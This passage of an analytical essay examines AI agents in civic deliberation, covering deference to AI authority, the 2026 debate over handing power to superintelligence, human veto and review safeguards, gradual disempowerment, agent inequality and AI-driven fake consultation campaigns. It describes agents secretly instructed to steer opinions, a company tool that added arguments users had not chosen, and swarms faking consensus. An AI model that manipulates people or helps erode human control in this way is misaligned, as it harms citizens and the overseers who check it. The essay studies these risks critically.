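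That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and the AI could have helped weak participants pass it. A second experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not.

People who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so it may not have caused the difference. Still, the pattern fits DemocracyNext's distinction between tools that support people's thinking and tools that replace it.

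The experiments show that 10 to 15 minutes of AI help can reduce performance immediately afterwards. They don't show that the effect lasts or grows with use. Some people may have kept their skills but been less motivated because they were annoyed at losing a helpful tool halfway through.

It is plausible that people who let an AI summarise their discussions will become worse at listening or compromising, since people learn those skills by practising them, but for now this is a conjecture. So is the larger claim that a society which automates its assemblies will lose the ability to govern itself. Chwalisz and colleagues call for long-term studies to measure how different designs affect each capacity.

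### What would settle the question

A good experiment would randomly assign residents to rooms with no agent, an agent limited to a few short messages with sources, or an agent with no limit on how much it writes. All the rooms would discuss the same invented budget, so the result would not affect anyone's real public services. In some rooms, the researchers would secretly instruct the agent to favour housing, and they would explain this to everyone afterwards.

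Fact-checkers would assess what each agent had said and left out. Participants would record their opinion, confidence and main reason after every round. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a version of this method, in which AI agents gradually change sides while a person reports their opinion and confidence. A participant whose opinion followed the number of agents on each side, even when the agents offered no new reasons, would be conforming.

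The researchers would then show participants the agent's instructions, errors and omissions, and ask whether they wanted to change their minds. If many people in the rooms with a secret instruction then stopped supporting housing, the agent had probably steered them. Participants from the other rooms would need to see an equally detailed report on their own agent, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that hinting at bias can be enough to make people reject good information.

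Follow-up should continue for at least a year, with interviews after one, six and twelve months. Opinions will drift in every group, so the study should compare people who had an agent with people who didn't. Interviewers would ask participants for their opinions and reasons, then have them deliberate about a new question without any AI, while judges who didn't know who had used an agent scored the discussion. If the people who had used agents could still explain their views and argued as well as everyone else, there would be little reason to think the agents had done their thinking for them. If they still wanted housing but could no longer say why, the city would have changed their opinions without giving them reasons they could use.

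## Who should have the last word, and does a human vote secure it?

Most designs for mixed deliberation end with people approving the result. Zaghouani's blueprint, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, requires ratification with a right of veto, and Tessler and colleagues want people to be able to reject whatever their AI mediator writes. The reason for a human vote is obvious while AI makes mistakes that residents can see, but less so if an AI could divide the $40 million better than they would. A vote may also give residents less control than it appears to.

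### The case for deferring to a better judge

Joseph Raz, whose view of autonomy requires an adequate range of options, also developed the theory of authority that best supports deferring to such an AI. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

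- Normal justification: people act more in line with the reasons that apply to them if they follow the authority than if they don't.
- Dependence: the authority reaches its decisions by trying to weigh those same reasons.
- Independence: on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

Authority in this sense is stronger than advice. If an AI had authority over the bus timetable, the night-shift nurse couldn't weigh its decision against her need for the 5 a.m. bus. She would have to set her need aside, because the AI was supposed to have considered it already.

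Raz doesn't think this makes people servile. As Kirby explains, a person who follows an authority still relies on her own judgement, because she uses it to decide whom to follow. If residents want a safe city and good value for money, and an AI is better at achieving both, they get more of what they want by obeying it.

They also need a way to know that the AI is better. Kirby quotes Raz's statement that "to exist authorities must be knowable." *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that people needn't understand an authority's reasoning if they can assess its track record, but that even the track record could be hard to assess if an AI is far more capable than they are. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, considers the requirement that authorities be knowable a weakness in Raz's theory even for human authorities.

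Residents could also follow the AI by habit but overrule it when it seems badly wrong. Travis Quigley argues that such a habit is likely to serve people better than complete deference to the state, and his argument also applies to AI. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 decisions right. If residents correct three of its five mistakes but wrongly overrule one good decision, 97 decisions turn out right. Keeping the power to overrule improves results as long as residents correct more mistakes than they introduce. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

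### Deciding facts and deciding values

Residents have good reason to defer to the AI on how high the river will rise. They can compare its forecasts with the water level every winter, and few of them would want to work out the answer themselves. Kirby distinguishes authority that gives people reasons to act from authority that gives them reasons to believe something. The AI's flood forecast has the second kind, so residents can believe it and still vote against the wall.

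How much flood protection is worth compared with housing is a question about values, and Raz's theory still applies to it. He thought that reasons are facts, which people can get wrong, so an AI might in principle judge values better than they do. This would be hard to show, because no later event will settle whether flood protection mattered more than housing. Residents could check whether the AI agrees with them, but that would test how well it predicts their values, not whether it judges values better than they do.

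The independence condition gives a further reason not to defer. Raz describes autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world", who make some things valuable by committing to them. A matchmaker with a perfect record still has no right to choose someone's husband. Similarly, a city that chooses parks over a faster road is partly deciding what sort of place to be, and an AI that made the same choice for it would take that decision away.

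This reply works less well for a city than for a marriage. One vote among 1,000 rarely decides anything, so a resident hardly creates her own moral world by voting. Defenders of the human vote need to show that governing together is valuable in itself. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that people are not collectively self-determining if those who exercise power over them lack the authority to do so. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* holds that Raz's normal justification condition fails to capture what makes a democracy legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund warns against the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing more entitles someone to rule.

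Raz allows other reasons to outweigh the value of deciding for oneself. If residents were about to reject a flood wall that would almost certainly save hundreds of lives, their right to make the mistake would seem less important. But most budget questions mix facts and values. An AI may estimate the likelihood of a flood better than anyone, but whether a wall that fails once a century is safe enough also depends on how much risk people will accept to house more families.

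### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about a similar question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

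Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in ...", even if people make worse decisions.

Rival executives objected to any such handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

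Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as replying that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". The full text of his reply, in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, adds that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which he had mixed views. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios stood by its report, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

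None of these executives publicly defended government by AI. Those who expect it often seem resigned to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected AI to rule humanity permanently and said, "It's not my preferred outcome." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus" and said, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

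Raz's conditions help explain why the two sides could agree on so much. Self-driving cars have a crash record that anyone can check, and many passengers don't mind who steers. Governing fails the independence condition, and Amodei's remark about staying in charge despite making worse decisions is close to Raz's reasoning.

Mixed deliberation is hard to classify as either a task or governing. In his reply, Amodei cited his own essay, which supports AI that helps citizens by combining their opinions and looking for compromise. Drafting a budget from 1,000 comments is such a task. But if residents approve every draft, the AI is in effect setting the budget.

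On November 30, OpenAI and the British government called for people to stay in control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the company thinks people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues what they intend.

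The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails. The first would require that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his proposal with the position of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

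Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the AI companies have a workable way to keep people in charge. He thinks most of their leaders know that people don't want a handover. But he knows of only one alternative that he thinks isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. A city budget is a much easier case, because residents can refuse a draft. Burnham's guardrail still requires more than a right of refusal, since people also have to notice that something is wrong.

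### What each safeguard can correct

A city can let people vote on the result, block it, change it or withdraw from the process. These powers correct different mistakes.

| Safeguard | What it can correct | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification: a result needs a final human vote | A budget that most voters recognise as bad | Harm to a minority, and mistakes that voters don't notice |
| Veto: one person or group can block a result | Serious harm to whoever holds the veto | Harm to everyone else |
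| Revision: people can change a text or correct their agent | Wrong figures, softened wording and omissions that somebody spots | Decisions that have already taken effect |
| Exit: people can leave or dismiss their agent | Future misrepresentation | The budget, which still applies to them |

A veto can protect the nurse better than a vote she is bound to lose, but a city can't give one to everybody. If each of 1,000 residents had a 1% chance of blocking any draft, only about one draft in 23,000 would pass. A narrower veto could work, such as a right for people who depend on the early buses to delay any cut until the council has heard from them.

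A decision can be revised only if someone can reconsider it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that without justifications, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration, rule by algorithm becomes "governance by no one". Residents would be in roughly this position if their objections went back to the same model and no official was responsible for the answer.

### Voting on a text that someone else wrote

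Even if everyone reads the final budget, a yes-or-no vote leaves the agenda, the options and the wording to whoever drafted it. How much power this gives the drafter depends on what happens if people vote no.

Suppose most residents want $10 million for flood defences, and the further a budget is from that figure, the less they like it. If they reject the draft budget, last year's stays in force, with $2 million for flood defences. They would approve a draft with $17.9 million, because that is $7.9 million more than they want, while last year's figure is $8 million less.

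In general, if *m* is the amount voters want and *q* is the amount they get by voting no, they will accept any draft *x* for which

|*x* − *m*| < |*q* − *m*|.

Here they will accept any draft between $2 million and $18 million. If voting no gave them $9 million instead, they would accept only those between $9 million and $11 million. A vote gives people much more control when the result of voting no is tolerable.

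This matters even if the drafter has no hidden motive. An AI mediator that tends to favour large construction projects could propose $17.9 million, and a comfortable majority would approve it. The organisers might then cite the vote as proof that the AI had found what residents wanted.

The city could reduce the drafter's power by letting residents amend the figures, or by sending a rejected draft back for redrafting instead of reverting to last year's budget. It could also give residents a say in how the software chooses drafts. Zaghouani's software would weigh expected approval against other goals, such as covering the main groups of opinions and not erasing strong criticisms. He proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree beforehand on limits for these weights, in a signed "deliberation constitution". This would give people some control early on, although a resident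 may struggle to tell how changing the weights would affect her bus.

### Do people catch an AI's mistakes?

All four safeguards rely on people noticing what is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, makes people less likely to notice.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that explanations can make people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making joint human-AI decisions more accurate, particularly when people follow wrong advice. An AI that gives reasons for its budget could therefore win more approval without better scrutiny. In another study, knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking.

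People don't always trust machines too much. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research in which people stopped relying on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even though the algorithms still outperformed humans. Doctors in another study accepted some parts of an AI's treatment recommendations and rejected or postponed others. Residents who overlook a serious error in one year's budget might reject a sound budget the next year because of a trivial mistake.

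"Cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an AI's advice, reduce overreliance but make the software less pleasant to use. A city could, for example, ask residents to write down their own division of the $40 million before showing them the draft. Vicente and Matute found that warning people about AI errors also helps them reject wrong suggestions.

Most of this research concerns one person taking advice on a task that researchers chose, and much of it predates agents that can complete whole activities. A public vote could work better because more people would be checking for errors. If 1,000 voters each have an independent 1% chance of spotting an error, somebody almost certainly will. That person has to convince the others before the vote, so the city would need to leave time for objections and send them to every voter. The chances are also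 not independent if all the voters read the same AI summary, since they would all miss an error that the summary left out.

### The hours that checking takes

An AI representative makes the problem worse, because it can act in far more places than its owner can watch. Suppose the nurse's agent joins 30 deliberations a week. In each one it writes an opinion, ranks the proposals and suggests a group statement. If she needs four minutes to check each output, her weekly review takes

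30 × 3 × 4 = 360 minutes,

or six hours. The agent was supposed to save her from attending meetings, and checking it properly would take most of a working day.

In half an hour, she can check seven of the 90 outputs. If nine of the 90 misrepresent her, and she picks seven at random and recognises every error she reads, she has a 53% chance of finding at least one. On average, she would find 0.7 errors and miss more than eight. Few Habermolt users ever revised an opinion, which is not surprising.

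Another AI could choose which outputs the nurse sees, as Habermolt's weekly email does, but she would then depend on that AI's judgement of what matters. Zaghouani cites CounselBench, a test with 2,000 expert evaluations, in which AI judges consistently overrated the models' responses and overlooked safety issues. It would be safer for the nurse to spend part of her half hour on outputs the AI had flagged and the rest on randomly chosen ones, which would sometimes reveal what it had missed.

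For 1,000 represented residents, checking every output would take 6,000 hours a week, the equivalent of 150 full-time jobs. Estimating how often the agents go wrong would take far less time. The city could choose 400 outputs at random and ask the person behind each one to check it, which would take most of them four minutes. If 10% were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The city would learn whether it could trust the agents in general, but mistakes in the other 89,600 outputs would go uncorrected.

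The nurse could also let her agent do less. An agent that joined only the three deliberations she cared about most would need 36 minutes of checking a week. She would lose her voice in the other 27, but she could answer for what the agent said in the three it joined.

### Can people keep the vote and lose their influence?

Some AI safety researchers think people could keep all their formal powers and still lose control, in a process they call gradual disempowerment. This could happen if AI became a better choice than people in more and more roles, including work, decision-making, art and companionship, without any AI system plotting against anyone or suddenly becoming much more capable. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and voters. As that dependence shrinks, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if everyone still has a legal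 right to vote.

In the city, this could happen through a series of sensible decisions. In the first year, the council's budget staff check the AI's draft line by line. By the fourth year, they have found so few mistakes that the council cuts most of their jobs. By the eighth, nobody in the building can write a budget without the AI. Residents still vote each year under the same rules, but the fallback is now much worse. Rejecting the budget would leave the city with nothing to spend, so residents always approve it.

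Ball (2026) likewise argues in *The Silent Consensus* that competition can push people to give up control without any formal handover. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that within 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore."

There are good objections to the argument. New technology has usually left people better off, despite earlier fears. People also have a strong interest in stopping the process, and a council that notices its staff losing their skills can hire and train more people. AI might also help people keep up. Mowshowitz reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor other AI so that humans stay in control, although Barak thinks the current path will not succeed.

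These replies show that gradual disempowerment is avoidable, but they depend on somebody noticing it in time, which is hard when each step saves money and the drafts keep improving. The argument for gradual disempowerment is also a forecast, so examples like the city's lost budget staff illustrate it but are not evidence that it will happen.

### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults with experience of AI which tasks they would hand to an AI agent. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person considered one task from each area. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than those involving mental health, physical health or professional work.

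People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task, or expected it to save them money. They wanted less if they worried that automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for other factors.

When participants answered in their own words, they often favoured what Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of a task as long as people stay involved, supervise it or have the final say. Similarly, an earlier study of 844 work tasks, which the paper cites, found that workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

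None of the nine areas was politics, so the survey can't show whether people would let an agent speak for them about a budget. They might see an AI representative as help with communication, which people were fairly willing to delegate, or as help with a personal judgement, where they might be more reluctant. The answers were also about imagined situations, and people may sincerely want the final say without wanting to spend six hours a week using it.

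### A way to measure control

Organisers often report how many people approved a result, but a high approval rate could mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it. A better test would be to plant changes that residents would reject if they noticed them. A planted change might move $2 million from the early buses to parks, turn a guarantee into an aspiration, or omit an option that many people had asked for. The organisers would warn residents that some drafts contained such changes, and would remove them before any budget took effect.

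A simple score would then be

*C* = share of planted changes that people stop − share of sound clauses that they stop.

People who approve everything or reject everything score 0, and people with perfect control score 1. The warning would make residents more alert than usual, so their score would probably overstate how much control they normally have.

The organisers should also record where objections fail. Suppose somebody notices 80% of the planted changes, objects to half of those, and succeeds 60% of the time. This stops 24% of the changes. If people also strike out 4% of the sound clauses, *C* is 0.2. In this example, making it easier to object would help more than getting people to read more carefully, because somebody already notices most of the changes.

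Repeating the test every year would give early warning of gradual disempowerment. If the score fell from 0.6 to 0.2, residents would be losing influence even if the voting rules had not changed. Each year, the city could also have residents and staff divide a small part of the budget, perhaps $1 million, without AI. If they could no longer do it, the city would know that it had no practical alternative to the AI's draft, with time left to train people before the next $40 million vote.

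## Is influence still equal when agents speak for people?

Even if residents can stop a bad draft, some may have had much more influence than others in writing it. Political equality in deliberation means that everyone has the same opportunity to influence the result, not that every argument has the same effect. Deliberation would be pointless if good arguments did no better than bad ones. Nobody has grounds for complaint if the night-shift nurse wins people over because she knows that no other bus reaches the hospital before six, but other residents do if a property developer wins people over because his software writes longer messages.

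Human discussion often falls short of this ideal. Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young, critics of deliberative theory, argued that deliberation reproduces the inequalities of the society around it. People with status and education speak more, and others take them more seriously. The rules of a discussion can reduce or worsen these inequalities. In experiments by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, women who were outnumbered spoke less than their share under majority rule, but the gap disappeared when the group had to decide unanimously.

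AI makes some ways of equalising influence easier to apply. It can translate as people talk, and Hyperchat's small rooms limit how many people a domineering speaker can interrupt. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, every agent sends one message per round under an alias, so nobody can take extra turns or gain influence from a job title. But when agents speak for people, influence can become unequal because of differences between the agents rather than the people.

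### What 5,947 simulated deliberations found

To find out which differences matter, Anthis and colleagues ran 6,000 deliberations among agents that spoke for invented Americans. They dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947. In each deliberation, five agents argued over how to divide a budget among four priorities for AI policy, and a separate model drafted the budget. The researchers randomly varied six things: the length of each agent's messages, how cooperative and how analytical it was, whether it stated numbers, when it spoke, and which model it ran on.

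They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one each invented person had wanted beforehand. If *p*ⱼ is the percentage the person wanted for priority *j* and *g*ⱼ is the percentage the group gave it, then

similarity = 100 − ½ Σⱼ |*p*ⱼ − *g*ⱼ|.

Suppose a resident wants to split the city's money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% between housing, buses, parks and flood defences, and the group gives each 25%. The differences of 15, 5, 5 and 15 add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80. The formula halves the sum because each dollar in the wrong place is counted twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. A score of 80 means that 20% of the money, or $8 million of the $40 million, would have to move to give her the budget she wanted.

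Five of the six factors made a difference. The sizes of the effects in the table come from a follow-up with 6,000 deliberations in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models. The sizes for length and cooperation are the reported slopes multiplied by the full range of each factor.

| Factor | Main experiment | Size in the follow-up, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Message length, about 5 to 100 words | Longer messages had more influence | 3.4 from shortest to longest |
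| Cooperativeness, 1 to 10 | Less cooperative agents had more | 3.1 from most to least cooperative |
| Numbers | Stating them helped, and accurate ones helped more than exaggerated ones | 2.5 for accurate numbers, 2.1 for exaggerated |
| Speaking order | Later speakers had more | 1.8 from first to fifth |
| Model | Claude Opus 5 had the most and Mistral Large the least | 1.3 between the highest and lowest Gemini models |
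| Analytical style, 1 to 10 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Each effect looks small, but a person can combine several of them. If the effects add up, someone whose agent writes 100 words, gives no ground and states numbers will get a budget about nine points closer to her wishes than someone whose agent does the opposite. In the city, nine points would be $3.6 million.

The last row compares analytical agents, which built structured arguments, with agents at the other end of the scale, which relied on personal stories and emotional appeals. Neither type had an advantage, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who worries that norms about how to argue properly exclude some people.

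### Getting what you want without having caused it

A resident who wanted 25% for everything would score 100 in the example above even if she had taken no part in the meeting, so similarity to the result is an imperfect sign of having influenced it. In the follow-up by Anthis and colleagues, the final budgets scored 75.0 for similarity to what the represented people wanted. Budgets from other groups on the same topic, in which those people had no agent, scored 68.8. Being represented therefore added 6.2 points, which is less than the nine-point difference between the most and least effective instructions.

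The comparisons in the table are more trustworthy than the raw scores because the researchers assigned instructions at random. People with long-winded agents therefore wanted about the same budgets, on average, as people with terse ones, so any consistent difference in similarity must come from the agents.

A bigger reason for caution is that language models played every role, including the people the agents spoke for. Real people might give vaguer instructions or change their minds. A single model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote all the drafts in both experiments, so the advantage of long or late messages might be specific to that model. If so, the city could reduce the inequality by changing how it drafts the budget, without restricting what agents say.

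### When some people have better agents

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of inequality: whether people have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technology because they compete directly with each other and one person can delegate to many at once. A rule of one agent per resident would equalize the number of agents, if the city can enforce it. It wouldn't stop the property developer from paying for a better model or hiring someone who knows how to instruct it.

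The best evidence that an agent's quality matters comes from trade. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell belongings for them. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with it paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one.

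People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with stronger agents did, and 11 of the 28 who had tried both models preferred their results with the weaker one. A city may therefore not be able to rely on residents to complain if their agents let them down.

Other research on bargaining suggests that agents can pass on inequality between their owners. In simulated negotiations in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. In an experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people wrote the instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated for themselves, perhaps because some wrote better instructions.

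It isn't clear which instructions work. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, whereas uncooperative agents did better in the simulated deliberations. This may be because a seller can turn down a pushy buyer and sell to somebody else, but nobody in the simulations could take the budget elsewhere. If every resident told their agent to be uncooperative, the advantage would largely cancel out and the group would be left with agents that refuse to compromise.

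An agent can also put its owner at a disadvantage because it is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports an experiment in which players divided points with opponents labelled as human or AI. Even when the researchers described the AI as a delegate, players with a human label offered it 2.49 points on average, compared with 3.17 for an opponent labelled human. Clear labels protect other participants from being fooled, but they might reduce the nurse's influence if her agent speaks for her while her neighbours speak for themselves.

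People who take part in person can also be at a disadvantage. One participant in the 746-person study found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in a direct discussion. A resident who types 20 words while every agent around her writes 100 may have less influence than a neighbour who stayed at home and let an agent speak for him.

The developer can already send a lawyer to a public meeting, while the nurse can't send anyone, so none of this shows that agents make things worse than they are now. Sharp and colleagues point out that cheap, capable agents could draft proposals and run campaigns for people who could never afford the help. They also expect people with few alternatives to depend most on their agents, and so to be most exposed when an agent fails. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than existing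 inequality.

### Word limits, a shared model and random order

Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, such as ten chances to speak at moments of its choosing, but they haven't tested this. The budget would limit how often an agent speaks but not how much it says, so the city would also need a word limit. Public bodies have begun to need such limits for ordinary mail. *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, UA.News' summary of a Guardian article, quotes a leader of local-government lawyers who estimates that most complaints are now ten times longer than before chatbots. Some ombudsmen have responded by limiting their length.

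A word limit treats people equally only if their needs take equally long to explain. Someone can ask for "more parks" in two words, but the nurse has to explain her shift, the missing alternatives and the drivers who won't come to her street. The city could allow everyone a longer statement at the start and keep later messages short.

The city could also provide one model for everyone. This would remove the gap between companies' models, which was wider in the main experiment than the gap within the Gemini family. But differences in skill would remain, and in the follow-up the choice of instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Every agent would also share the same biases, and residents who distrusted the city's model would have no alternative. A sensible compromise is to offer everyone a good free agent, which *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* calls a baseline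 service, and let people use their own under the same limits.

Random speaking order gives everyone the same chance of going last, but in each deliberation only one agent gets that advantage. Over 30 deliberations, the advantage would mostly even out. For a single vote on $40 million, it would be fairer to rotate the order so that each agent speaks last equally often, or to shuffle the messages before the drafting model reads them.

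The advantage that residents get from stating numbers may be the easiest to remove, because the interviewer can ask everybody for them. Some residents won't know what their priority costs, but the nurse's agent, for example, could look up the cost of the 5 a.m. bus and check the figure with her before using it.

### Participants who don't exist

All these rules assume that each agent belongs to one real person. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes what could happen when agents don't. A malicious swarm is a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied language, and adapt to replies with little human help. A swarm could join many communities at once and make a fringe opinion look like common sense. Because people tend to copy their peers, these fake accounts could persuade them without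 good arguments. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman imagines such a campaign, in which invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for a ballot measure in flawless local dialects.

The cases documented by late 2026 are cruder, and they come from written consultations rather than live deliberations. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that bots sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to its 2023 public consultation on smoking and vaping. The bots were identifiable because they sent many copies at high speed from a few internet addresses. All but two of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*, while 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. If everyone answered that question, counting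 the bot responses would have cut apparent support to about 19%. The government describes the bots only as automated programs, although news coverage called them AI, and a capable language model would not produce such obvious copies.

Other campaigns have used real people's names. In 2025 an air-quality agency in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances, sent through a platform that advertises its use of AI. Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the agency contacted a small sample of the senders. Three of the five who replied knew nothing about the emails, but five replies are too few to establish how many of the 20,000 were genuine. The platform's chief executive said that AI had not written the letters and that people might have forgotten sending them.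 Los Angeles Times' opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) reports that ten residents said they had not sent the messages in their names in a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* describes more than 12,000 comments to the US Labor Department that followed five templates, some signed with the names of people who had died, though nobody has shown that AI wrote them.

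The clearest use of AI involved people who did mean to take part. In 2026 the tobacco company Philip Morris offered smokers a tool that asked them a few questions and wrote a response to a European Union consultation on tobacco rules. Users chose from 12 "important aspects", 11 of which produced arguments against stricter regulation. When researchers tested the tool, it often added arguments that the user hadn't selected. NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s AI tool* (2026) reports that the researchers linked 370 Dutch responses to the tool with high confidence, and that only six of those supported tighter rules.

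Philip Morris said its campaign was contributing to public debate, but the Dutch advertising watchdog ruled that it fell under the country's ban on tobacco advertising (Tobacco Reporter, *Dutch Regulator Rules on PMI’s EU Consultation Campaign*, 2026). An AI representative could do the same thing to the nurse if the company that supplied it cared about the outcome.

### Proof of personhood and selection by lot

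Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a living human who has no other account. It would have stopped the British bots, and probably most of the letters in borrowed names if each sender had to confirm them. It would not have stopped the tobacco tool, because every user was a real person.

The simplest proof that an account belongs to a real person is an identity document, but Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have none. Scanning faces or eyes creates a privacy risk, and someone can hijack an account after it passes the check. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need to speak anonymously, as might a nurse who wants to criticise the hospital that employs her.

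Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously. For example, a registry could confirm that the nurse lives in the city and issue her a digital token. The discussion platform could check that the token was valid and unused, but not whose it was. Residents could still sell their tokens. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest small fees to deter bots, though a fee that a well-funded campaign could easily afford might keep poor residents away.

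Trying to detect fakes from how they behave avoids these checks but can silence real people. Someone who relies on AI to write good English may look like a bot. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that opponents can discredit genuine speakers with false accusations.

Selection by lot is another way to protect a deliberation from fake accounts. If anyone can sign up, 9,000 invented accounts can outnumber 1,000 residents. But if the city draws 1,000 names from its register of residents, it can't draw an invented account, because none is on the register. The city would still have to check that the people who log in are the ones it invited. A short video call or a meeting in person would help, though it would be harder for people who work nights.

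The greater drawback is that almost everyone in the city would lose the chance to take part, including people with the most at stake. The city could let anybody submit reasons and evidence while leaving decisions to the people drawn by lot. Sending the same argument 10,000 times would then achieve little, provided the organisers judged arguments by their content and ignored how often they arrived. A swarm of agents could still send thousands of different arguments, so the organisers would need help reading them.

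### What would settle the question

Whether agents narrow or widen inequality depends partly on whom researchers count. A study of participants alone would leave out everyone who currently has no influence because they never attend. Suppose a city has 100 better-off and 100 poorer residents, with these invented figures:

| | Attend a meeting | Influence of each | Send an agent | Influence of each |
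|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off residents | 30 | 6 points | 80 | 7 points |
| Poorer residents | 10 | 5 points | 60 | 4 points |

Agents widen the gap among those who take part from one point to three. But poorer residents' share of total influence rises from 22% to 30%, because many more of them take part.

Researchers could measure the real figures by inviting residents with a wide range of incomes and asking each one beforehand what budget they prefer. They would randomly assign everyone to one of three processes, each run with many groups: an ordinary meeting with a facilitator, a deliberation among agents that people choose and instruct themselves, or a deliberation among identical free agents with word limits and a rotating speaking order. They would measure a person's influence by how much closer her group's budget came to the one she preferred than the budgets of other groups in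 the same process did. Anyone who neither came nor sent an agent would count as having no influence.

If poorer residents had a larger share of the influence with either kind of agent than in the meetings, agents would have narrowed the gap. If their share rose only with the free agents, the city would have good reason to provide them and enforce the limits. The researchers should repeat the study a year later, because the gap may widen once some residents learn which instructions work.

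## Use by public bodies: acceptance, ownership and rules

A city can provide free AI agents and enforce word limits only if its officials understand and control the software. Few governments have got that far. Most that use AI in public participation use it to read what people have written, not to speak for them.

### What governments have tried

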